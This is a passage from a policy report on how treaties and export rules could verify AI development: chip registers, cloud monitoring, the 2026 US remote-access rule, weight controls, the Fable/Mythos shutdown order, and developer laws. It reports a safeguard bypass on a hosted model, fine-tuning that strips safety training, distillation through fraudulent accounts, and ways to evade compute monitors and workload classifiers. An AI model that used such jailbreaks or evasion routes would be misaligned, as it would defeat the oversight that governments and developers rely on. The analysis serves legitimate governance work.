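The mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. Registers and location checks can help show that a chip is where its owner claims. Inspectors would want meters or proofs of training to show, without reading the developer's code, that a training run stayed under an agreed limit, but these still need research. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough. If work began now, they would be in general use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, and Western dominance of chipmaking might not last that long.

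The grades come from published research, and where sources disagreed, the paper took the more cautious view. Companies may have made more progress than they have disclosed. New hardware could also spread faster than the estimate assumes. If capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the chips in use today would make up about 6% of the total after three years. But those chips, which have no meters, would still be equivalent to about 20 million H100s, more than enough to train a dangerous model.

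These devices don't have to be impossible to defeat. A state with specialised laboratories could probably overcome the protection on a chip it holds, but Ansari argues that doing this to thousands of chips one at a time would be impractical. A flaw introduced in design or manufacture is a greater concern, because it could affect every chip in a production run. The paper recommends aiming for hardware that shows evidence of tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, which a country can break but can't easily restore.

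### How many missing chips a register can tolerate

Suppose a register covers 10 million H100-class accelerators and inspectors cannot account for 1% of them. That sounds like good bookkeeping, but it leaves 100,000 chips. The time they would need for a secret training run is

T = C / (N × P × u)

C is the size of the run in FLOP, N the number of chips, P the peak speed of each chip (about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for an H100) and u the share of that speed the developer achieves. If u is 40%, the missing chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days. A single customer could own more than 1% of the chips in a register this size, since Megaspeed reportedly bought over 136,000 processors.

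A better way to set the permitted error is to start from the training run the agreement is meant to prevent. A violator willing to wait a year for that run to finish needs surprisingly few chips.

| Secret training run | Chips needed to finish in a year | Share of 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 800 | 0.008% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 8,000 | 0.08% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 80,000 | 0.8% |

The limit is a number of chips, so it becomes a smaller percentage of the world's stock as that stock grows. The number also falls as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls 3-fold in a year, a limit of 8,000 chips becomes about 2,700. The smuggling case over $160 million of chips involved roughly 5,000 chips, so a single undetected operation of that size could use up most of the 8,000-chip limit.

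Power monitoring can detect the larger evasions. The earlier comparison of inputs implies that 100,000 H100s would draw about 125 megawatts before cooling, which is hard to hide. The 8,000 chips would draw about 10 megawatts, no more than many ordinary data centres do.

A register would therefore need an error well below 0.1% to rule out a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on its own. Random checks could help achieve that. If a share m of registered chips is missing and inspectors ask to see n of them at random, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ. With m at 0.08%, checking about 3,750 chips gives a 95% chance, which is manageable even for a register of 10 million chips.

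A missing chip does not prove a breach, however, because owners lose chips, mistype serial numbers and throw away broken hardware. If owners report scrapping 2% of 10 million chips a year, 200,000 leave the register, and false reports about only 4% of those would hide 8,000 chips. To prevent this, owners would probably have to return dead chips or destroy them in front of a witness. Random checks also cannot detect chips that never entered the register, so it matters a great deal that estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ by 600,000 chips.

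### Fabs and chips on the six tests

| Test | Fabs | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Strong outside China, weak inside it | Moderate: few designers, but many resellers and a large unmarked stock |
| Visibility | Good for quantities and designs, poor for the final user | Poor today; fair with a register, location checks and inspections |
| Fit | Moderate: accelerators are easy to recognise, but production says nothing about safety | Good for limits on hardware, weak for promises to test models |
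| Authority | Strong in law, though Taiwan would hardly act without American support | Strong at the point of export, contested after delivery |
| Staying power | Probably until at least 2030 for the most advanced chips | Good for new frontier models, declining each year for older abilities |
| Reciprocity | Absent today, but possible | Absent today, but possible |

Taiwan has used its own authority over fabs against China, adding Huawei and SMIC to its export-control list in June 2025. But it relies on the United States for its security, so it is unlikely to impose inspections on American developers by itself.

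The United States has shown that chip licences can carry conditions. In January 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to consider sales to China of some accelerators, including Nvidia's H200, if the buyer had adequate security procedures and an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the chips. None of the conditions concerned AI safety. The same kind of licence could require buyers to register the chips and admit inspectors, and a buyer that didn't comply would lose its next delivery. This threat works only while the buyer wants more chips, because a seller can't take back those it has already delivered.

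Reciprocal inspections would be hard for both sides to accept. China would have to let inspectors count the output of SMIC's fabs, which would reveal how well its chip industry is doing. The United States would have to let inspectors count the accelerators in its data centres, which hold most of the world's AI computing power.

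## Data centres and cloud services

A cloud company can cut off a customer within minutes, whereas a halt in chip deliveries takes months to have an effect and a ban on lithography machines takes years. Data centres are also the first stage of the supply chain where it is possible to observe AI chips in use. Many proposals therefore treat cloud operators as regulatory intermediaries, private firms that check their customers on a government's behalf, much as banks check for money laundering.

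### What an operator can see

Cloud operators already keep detailed records to bill customers, run their services efficiently and catch fraud. According to Ansari, the records cover the type of accelerator, the number of chip-hours (one chip running for one hour), how the chips are networked, and the power and bandwidth they use. Operators also know who pays the bill, and they can collect all this without reading a customer's data or code.

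These records often show roughly what a customer is doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, so a customer that rents 5,000 accelerators in one tightly connected block and runs them at full load for two months is probably training a model. A company that only runs models to answer users' requests can use small, separate groups of chips, and its load tends to rise and fall with the time of day.

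An operator can also estimate how much computation a training run uses from its chip-hours. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so a run at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim in which each provider keeps a running total for every customer and raises a warning when the total reaches set fractions of a legal threshold. A warning at half the EU threshold would come after about 3.5 million chip-hours.

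A developer could avoid that warning by using 2.3 million hours at each of three companies, saving the partly trained model and moving it from one to the next. Only a regulator that combined the companies' records would notice, and it would need records from every country where the developer rents chips. It would still miss any training done on chips the developer owns.

The operator also can't tell from billing records what a run is for, because a model that designs toxins could take as many chip-hours as one that designs enzymes for farming. The records don't show whether the developer has tested the model for dangerous abilities either.

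The owner of the building sometimes knows even less. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, operated Nvidia chips on behalf of Alibaba in a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian company YTL. In such an arrangement, the landlord may know little more than how much floor space and electricity the tenant uses, while the tenant holds the records an inspector would want.

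### Telling AI training from other work

Operators could use software to sort workloads. In one test Ansari describes, researchers trained classifiers on the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which contains monitoring logs from a university computing cluster. The classifiers used power consumption and network traffic across the cluster, along with processor-core and memory activity inside each machine. They identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures.

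The users of that cluster had no reason to disguise their work. A developer evading a rule could disguise a run by pausing it at irregular intervals or adding useless calculations. If the disguise used 20% of the chips' capacity, the run would take only 25% longer. Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against deliberate evasion, and that accuracy falls when a developer spreads a run across several providers.

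Even with honest customers, 95% accuracy can produce many false alarms. Suppose an operator handles 10,000 jobs, including 100 training runs that a law covers. If the classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job, it flags 95 of the training runs and 495 of the other jobs, so only about one flag in six is correct. Operators could get fewer false alarms by checking only customers who use very large numbers of chip-hours. They would still need to ask those customers questions, and the law would need to penalise false answers.

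### American rules from 2023 to 2025

President Biden tried to give cloud companies this role in his October 2023 executive order on AI. The order required developers of very large models to report to the government, as well as owners of clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly 100,000 H100s. It also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models.

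The department proposed a rule on identity checks in January 2024 but had not finalised it when President Trump revoked the order a year later. Ansari considers the order a useful precedent because it showed that reporting by cloud providers was feasible. That seems generous for identity checks, since the rule never took effect.

Export law largely did not cover cloud computing. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009 that selling computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its rules, and repeated this view in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could therefore often rent one legally in another country.

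In its last week, the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required some cloud companies to ask whether customers planned to export the models they trained, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). Data-centre companies that wanted standing permission to import chips would have had to meet security standards, which included rules on ownership, staff, suppliers and cybersecurity, according to BIS's *Advanced Compute Resources*. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

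### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS's new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around chip controls by using data centres in third countries. It is an interim final rule, so it applies immediately while the public comments on it. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027.

The licence requirement applies to the chips, not to the computing service. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre abroad will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to a company that has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargo list has more than 20 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip power in US export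 rules.

Data centres that share resources and balance work among themselves count as one. Otherwise, an operator could stay under the threshold by putting a few hundred chips in each of several connected buildings. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing they sell to Chinese companies from the rest.

The rule also applies to chips that have already left the United States. If an operator in Brazil bought accelerators to serve local banks and later rented them to a Chinese developer, that change of use could require a licence. Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to the listed companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable.

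A separate provision requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they submit monthly reports. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or further licensing rules.

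The remote-access rule has one exemption that depends on what a customer computes. It covers commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses products or videos for users. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that the customer must use the chips exclusively for that purpose and meet reporting duties. Operators struggle to check exclusive use. A video company could train both its recommender and a language model on the same chips, and the two jobs might look similar in the billing records.

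Beijing threatened countermeasures. In Washington, the argument was partly about who wrote the rule. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, but a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the Treasury secretary had complained the week before that the Commerce Department was late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. Many lawmakers want stricter controls, and the House has passed a bill that would extend export law to remote access.

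### How much computing 12 million TPP allows

A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore equivalent to

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

If they achieve 40% of their peak speed, 760 H100s reach 10²⁵ FLOP in

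10²⁵ / (760 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁷ seconds

That is about 385 days. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could roughly halve the time, because an H100 does 8-bit operations twice as fast at the same TPP.

This threshold is low by industry standards. Megaspeed reportedly bought about 180 times as many processors. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the AI Diffusion Rule let a single buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year because BIS thought that amount posed no significant security risk. A cluster of 760 H100s would draw only about 1 megawatt before cooling, so it would be very hard to find by monitoring electricity use.

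The threshold limits how much capacity a data centre provides at one time, but not for how long. A Chinese developer could use 750 H100s for five years, performing about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, without the data centre's operator needing a licence under this provision. Frontier developers would be far ahead by then, so the rule could still keep a rival from the frontier, but it would do less to stop someone from reproducing an older model with dangerous abilities.

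A developer could also rent 750 chips from each of ten unrelated operators. To use them all for a single run, it would need fast connections between the sites, which might make them "linked" under the rule. But it could run ten separate projects without connecting the sites.

### What a safety condition would look like

The November rule is a denial measure. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes BIS's stated aim of undermining the ability of companies "headquartered in countries of concern" to train advanced models. Like the earlier chip controls, the rule restricts Chinese developers even if they test their models, and it doesn't cover a careless French developer.

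The same licence could carry a safety condition if governments changed what triggers it and what the customer has to do.

| | November 2026 rule | Possible safety condition |
|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | Those from China and other embargoed countries | Any customer above a set amount of computing |
| Measure | Capacity at one time | Capacity and total chip-hours |
| Operator's duties | Check who owns the customer | Check ownership, report large runs and admit inspectors |
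| Customer's duties | None concerning safety | Declare the run and let outside evaluators test the model |
| Main penalty | Operator loses future chips | Customer loses access; operator loses future chips |

Operators could enforce safety testing without having to judge whether a model was safe. An operator could provide computing time in instalments, for example 10²⁵ FLOP at a time, and an independent evaluator would report after each one whether the developer had completed the required tests. If the developer refused a test, the operator would withhold the next instalment. The developer would therefore face the penalty during the training run, while it still needed computing time.

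A large developer would struggle to move an unfinished training run elsewhere. Cruzes rates training as the least portable kind of AI work because it needs thousands of synchronised chips at a site with enough power, cooling and network capacity. Smaller runs are much easier to move. Operators would need a shared list of suspended customers. They would also need a quick appeal process, because a developer could lose weeks of work to a mistaken suspension.

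American licensing rules provide some precedents. The AI Diffusion Rule would have set standards for how a company ran its data centres, and BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put conditions on sales of chips such as the H200 to China. A duty to test models would go further because it would apply to the data centre's customer, who doesn't hold the licence, so the operator would have to write the duty into the rental contract.

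Operators also have reasons to be lenient. They lose revenue when they suspend a customer, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested in AI developers that rent their computers. Banks face fines if they ignore suspicious payments, and cloud companies would probably need a similar threat, with inspectors comparing their reports against their billing and power records. Some developers, including Google and Meta, run much of their work in their own data centres, where the operator and the customer are the same company, so an outside inspector would have to do all the checking.

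### Rival claims over a national cloud

Malaysia, which attracted 123.5 billion ringgit in data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, had a lot to lose when the November rule came into force. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the rule may put at risk projects that depend on Chinese AI customers.

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that data centre operators should comply with US AI chip rules (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). He also asked Washington to explain the licences and the limits on serving third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). Six days later, Tan reported that Malaysia's investment agency would advise all operators not to host or serve seven companies on the US blacklist,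 including Megaspeed and Speedmatrix.

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim set a limit on this cooperation on 1 December, when he told parliament that Malaysia would let the United States require American companies to export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. Malaysia would not accept similar conditions on companies from China or elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Anwar was talking about chip production and may take a different position on rented computing power.

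The conflict would be sharper over a national project. Suppose the Malaysian government pays for a national AI cloud in Johor with 3,000 H100s and hires a Singaporean company to run it. Malaysian universities use 2,000 of the chips, and the other 1,000 go to a Chinese developer whose rent helps cover the costs.

| Government | Basis of its claim | Strongest means of pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | The site is on its territory | Entering the building or shutting it down |
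| Singapore | The operator is a Singaporean company | Orders to the company and its directors |
| United States | The chips are subject to US export law | Withholding new chips |
| China | The customer is a Chinese company | Orders to the customer and penalties for the operator's business in China |

The Chinese developer's share exceeds 760 H100s, so the project would need an American remote-access licence. If the United States refused it, Malaysia could still order the operator to honour the developer's contract, and China could penalise the operator for breaking it. Malaysia would have the advantage at first, because its police can enter the site and American officials cannot. But the operator would soon need new chips, and the United States could refuse those too.

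A safety rule that treated all customers alike would give these governments less to fight about. Malaysia would be the natural inspector, since it needs no foreign permission to enter a building in Johor. But it would need staff who understood the monitoring data and a contract that gave them the data directly. If officials received only the operator's monthly summaries, they would depend on the company they were meant to check.

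Malaysia would also hesitate to be strict on its own. Anwar cited a $15 billion Google project as one reason to keep the support of American companies, and a company facing tough inspections in Johor could build its next data centre in Thailand. An American chip licence that required inspections in every importing country would remove that incentive to build elsewhere. Host governments would find the requirement easier to accept if they had helped to write it and if it also covered American companies' sites.

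### Data centres on the six tests

| Test | Data-centre sites | Cloud operators |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Strong for frontier training, weak for small clusters | Moderate: customers can split their work or buy their own chips |
| Visibility | Good for the size of large sites, poor for what the chips compute | Good for the payer's identity and total chip-hours, poor for purpose and testing |
| Fit | Good for limits on hardware | Good for large training runs, weak for small specialised models |
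| Authority | Strong for the host state, which may fear losing investment | Strong for the operator's home state; the United States also has influence through chip supplies |
| Staying power | Good for frontier training, declining for older abilities | The same, and American influence weakens if operators can buy good Chinese chips |
| Reciprocity | Absent today, but possible | Absent today, but possible |

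Reciprocity would require domestic laws as well as export licences. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI computing power is in the United States. If so, most of the world's accelerators are not subject to American export licences, which do not cover chips sold to data centres within the country. Congress would have to impose the same testing and inspection duties on domestic operators. China would have to do so for its own cloud companies, particularly where they use Huawei's chips, which American licensing officials cannot withhold.

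## Model weights, hosted access and developers

Rental contracts are the only way a data-centre operator can make its customers test their models, and a developer that owns its chips doesn't sign such a contract. Governments can instead regulate the finished model or the company that made it.

A government's control over a finished model depends on how the developer supplies it. If the weights are private, a government can forbid the developer to send them abroad. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the government has to act before they are released. With hosted access, the provider can refuse a request or close an account at any time.

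### Why nobody can recall a copied model

Copying model weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft as they would notice a missing accelerator, and each copy can be copied again. If 10,000 people had downloaded a model and each had a 99.9% chance of deleting it when asked, ten copies would survive on average, and the chance that none did would be about 1 in 22,000.

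Anyone who has the weights can also remove the model's safeguards. Gomes cites an experiment in which fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, undid a model's safety training with as few as ten examples for less than $0.20. Britain's AI Security Institute found that a few dozen examples and a few minutes were enough.

The $0.20 attack was on a hosted OpenAI model, so keeping the weights private doesn't prevent such attacks if the provider sells fine-tuning. But a provider can inspect the customer's training examples, test the altered model and close the customer's account, which a developer can't do once it has published its weights.

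Gomes argues that restricting open-weight models may increase the danger. Users would turn to informal copies or to foreign providers with less oversight, and poorer countries would lose one of their few ways to get AI they can run themselves. This is a good argument against trying to withdraw models that are already public, but a weaker one against testing new models before publication, because a delay of a few weeks would probably not drive many users elsewhere. Gomes would rely partly on safeguards built into chips, but most of that hardware is still years away.

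### The American control on closed weights

The United States has written one general export control on model weights, ECCN 4E091, which it added to the export-control list through the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The control covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Faegre Drinker, but not weights that were freely available to the public, as Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, so more closed models would have become exempt as open ones improved.

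*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), in AGORA's archive of AI laws, also extends the control to weights that foreign companies produced in data centres with American-controlled chips. A developer that trained such a model in Paris on Nvidia accelerators could have needed an American licence to send the weights to a company in India.

The rule's security standards for data centres also required companies to keep covered weights on dedicated devices, and to limit and monitor how fast data could leave through any interface. If someone could extract the weights through an interface in six months or less, the company had to restrict that interface to a narrow set of functions. Extracting a 1-terabyte file in six months requires about 63 kilobytes a second, less than an ordinary video call uses. An inspector could check measures like these, so they are a useful model for a safety agreement, even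 though this rule served another purpose.

The same standards allowed companies to sell hosted access and exempted the intentional publication of weights. A developer that could not send its weights to a foreign customer could therefore still sell that customer hosted access, or publish the weights for anyone to use. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains that open weights were exempted because nobody can practically contain them after publication.

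The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, with a separate compliance date of 15 May, according to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally repealed it in November 2026 as part of the remote-access rule for data centres, and Morrison Foerster lists ECCN 4E091 among the provisions removed on 19 November. BIS also confirmed that it had never enforced the rule, so there is no record of whether companies would have obeyed the control or how officials would have detected a breach.

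### The open-weight lag and distillation

Even a perfect control on closed weights would restrict access to a dangerous ability only until an open-weight model matched it. Recent estimates suggest that open-weight models lag closed ones by three to seven months.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open-weight model with earlier proprietary scores | 93 days |
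| Raschka, December 2026 | The American open-weight model Amazon Ergo with earlier proprietary scores | 177 days |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task that models can complete | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | Ability in cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

The shortest estimate of how far open-weight models lag, in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), is for Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Mozilla favours open models, but the estimate in its *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) is close to the four months it cites from Epoch AI. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag in a more directly dangerous ability. These comparisons use released models, so open-weight models are probably further behind the strongest models inside the laboratories.

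Distillation helps other developers catch up without access to the weights. A developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had exchanged more than 16 million messages with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 messages per account, which could easily pass for ordinary use.

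A control that covers only the weights file does nothing to prevent distillation. To prevent it, a provider has to know who its customers are and look for patterns across many accounts, and other providers have to do the same. A developer that copies a model this way still needs a capable model of its own and the chips to train it, so distillation saves time and research more than it replaces computing power.

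### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against being used for cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners, for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

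*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

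Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department impose a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. The department had used such letters before to block chip sales to China, but never to cut off foreign nationals everywhere from a product.

Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that criticised the order, says both models were offline by midnight. It points out that people sign up with little more than an email address, can disguise their location with cheap software, and can forward answers to anyone.

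The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the bypass could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that every model it tested, including older ones of its own and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit code. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated. If Anthropic was right, foreign users blocked by the order could get the same capability elsewhere.

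### How the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists the three commitments in Lutnick's letter. Anthropic would look for security risks and address them, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane represented a customer that sued over the order, so it was not a neutral observer. Anthropic described its undertakings in more detail:

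- The government gets early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and can test their safeguards before release.
- Anthropic tells officials quickly about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse.
- It provides staff and computing power for joint research.
- It works with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Government testers examined the safeguards and agreed they were very strong.

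This is the closest any American export control has come to enforcing a safety commitment. The order began as a denial of exports, but the government lifted it in return for promises about testing and reporting, and Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose it if Anthropic broke them. The detailed terms are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic is keeping them. Spencer Fane notes that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing the controls and includes no provision for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

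### Is answering a prompt an export?

Commerce cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for applying that regulation to all foreign persons regardless of country.

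Rozenshtein distinguishes the model's weights, its outputs and access to the running model. The weights are plainly technology that export law can cover, but customers never receive them. A detailed output sent to a customer could also count as technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item. The order restricted access, which is the hardest of the three to fit into the law.

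For users inside the United States, the dispute depends on what "release" means. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who sends a prompt sees no weights, architecture or source code, so nothing has been released. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, in line with its earlier advice on cloud computing.

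Commerce could reply that distillation makes access equivalent to release, because a rival can reproduce much of a model from enough of its answers. The Harvard essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a compiled program, yet the regulations exclude compiled programs from the rule on releases to foreign persons. The comparison is good, though distilling a model at scale may now be easier than reconstructing a large program.

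The House bill on remote access suggests that many legislators doubted BIS already had the power to regulate it. BIS avoided the question in its November rule by licensing chips instead of computing services.

No court has settled the matter. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The government's position looks weak on access and stronger on particular dangerous outputs, judging by the published arguments.

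### A fast penalty without a published standard

The June order showed that a government can stop a hosted model within hours. No other control point in the supply chain works as quickly on a model already in use. If a model earns $20 million a day, an 18-day suspension could also cost its developer up to $360 million, depending on how much customers spend on the company's other models instead.

A shutdown deters unsafe conduct only if developers know what will trigger it. Anthropic gave the government a preview of the model before release but still lost access to its market three days after launch. A developer that expects the same treatment whether or not it cooperates has less reason to cooperate. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI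 models offline* (2026).

One missing element is a way to judge how serious a bypass is. Anthropic has proposed scoring each bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says the Amazon bypass would score very low on added ability. Governments could use such a scale, but they would need their own testers to apply it, because Anthropic is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

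The government's own framework does not fill the gap. An executive order of 2 June called for voluntary reviews of frontier models before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the resulting framework covers only closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks, and defines neither term clearly. The White House did not plan to publish it. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, but a voluntary American review would have little influence over Chinese developers. An industry adviser quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Moonshot's and Alibaba's open models.

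Using the power also has a drawback for the United States. The R Street Institute argues that the order drew attention to the risk of depending on American models and gave other countries a reason to build their own. A customer can switch to another hosted model far faster than a chipmaker can replace a lithography machine.

### Laws that bind the developer

Rules can also apply to the developer itself, whatever form its models take. The main developer rules differ in what they require and in how officials would discover a breach.

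| Law | Developers covered | Main duties | How officials learn of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with the heaviest duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Evaluate models, reduce serious risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | The European Commission can demand documents and test models |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with most duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days | Incident reports and protected whistleblowers |
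| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Incident reports |
| Illinois's SB 315 (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Auditors |
| China's generative AI measures | Companies that offer such services to the public in China | Keep outputs within content rules; many services must pass a security assessment | Registration and review |

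The details of the New York law come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the details of the Illinois audits come from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Illinois was the first state to require such audits.

The EU has the strongest penalties. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. It can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is $600 million. If skipping a safety evaluation would save that developer $10 million, the maximum fine would make skipping it unprofitable once the chance of detection passed about 1.7%.

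California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, and New York's law caps them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A single $1 million fine could not deter a developer that stood to gain $10 million, even if detection were certain. Bad publicity and lawsuits may add to the loss, but the state laws do more to reveal breaches than to punish them. SB 53 penalises developers for departing from safety frameworks they write themselves, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise little.

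The EU's rules have a gap for open-weight models. Gomes explains that someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification is significant, which the Commission's guidelines judge largely by the computing power used. Removing a model's safeguards takes almost no computing power. The original developer remains responsible for the model's release, and the Commission can order a recall, but a recall cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

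China's rules show that a government can require approval before launch, though they mainly aim to control content. A 2024 technical standard calls for providers to keep at least 2,000 test questions on subjects such as political content, discrimination and privacy. The rules don't apply to research or to services not offered to the public in China, so they leave a Chinese developer largely free to publish a model for foreign users without testing whether it can help with cyberattacks or weapons.

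### Does market access spread the rules?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's influence over foreign companies that want European customers. She argues that it works best when a company finds it impractical to make a separate product for Europe.

Safety evaluations fit that condition well. If they cost €20 million and a developer earns €500 million a year in the EU, the developer will pay for them. Because it sells the same model elsewhere, customers in India get an evaluated model too. Content filters spread less easily because a provider can switch them on or off by country.

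Companies sometimes withhold products. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU about four months after the United States and Britain, following questions from Ireland's privacy regulator. In 2024 Meta denied European companies a licence for its open-weight models that process images, and blamed unpredictable regulation. These disputes were mostly about privacy, so they are only indirect evidence about safety rules. Google could keep Bard out of Europe because it hosted the chatbot, whereas Meta could withhold only legal permission to use a file that anyone could copy.

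Most large developers have accepted the EU's safety rules so far. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply with the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, though the act still applies to it.

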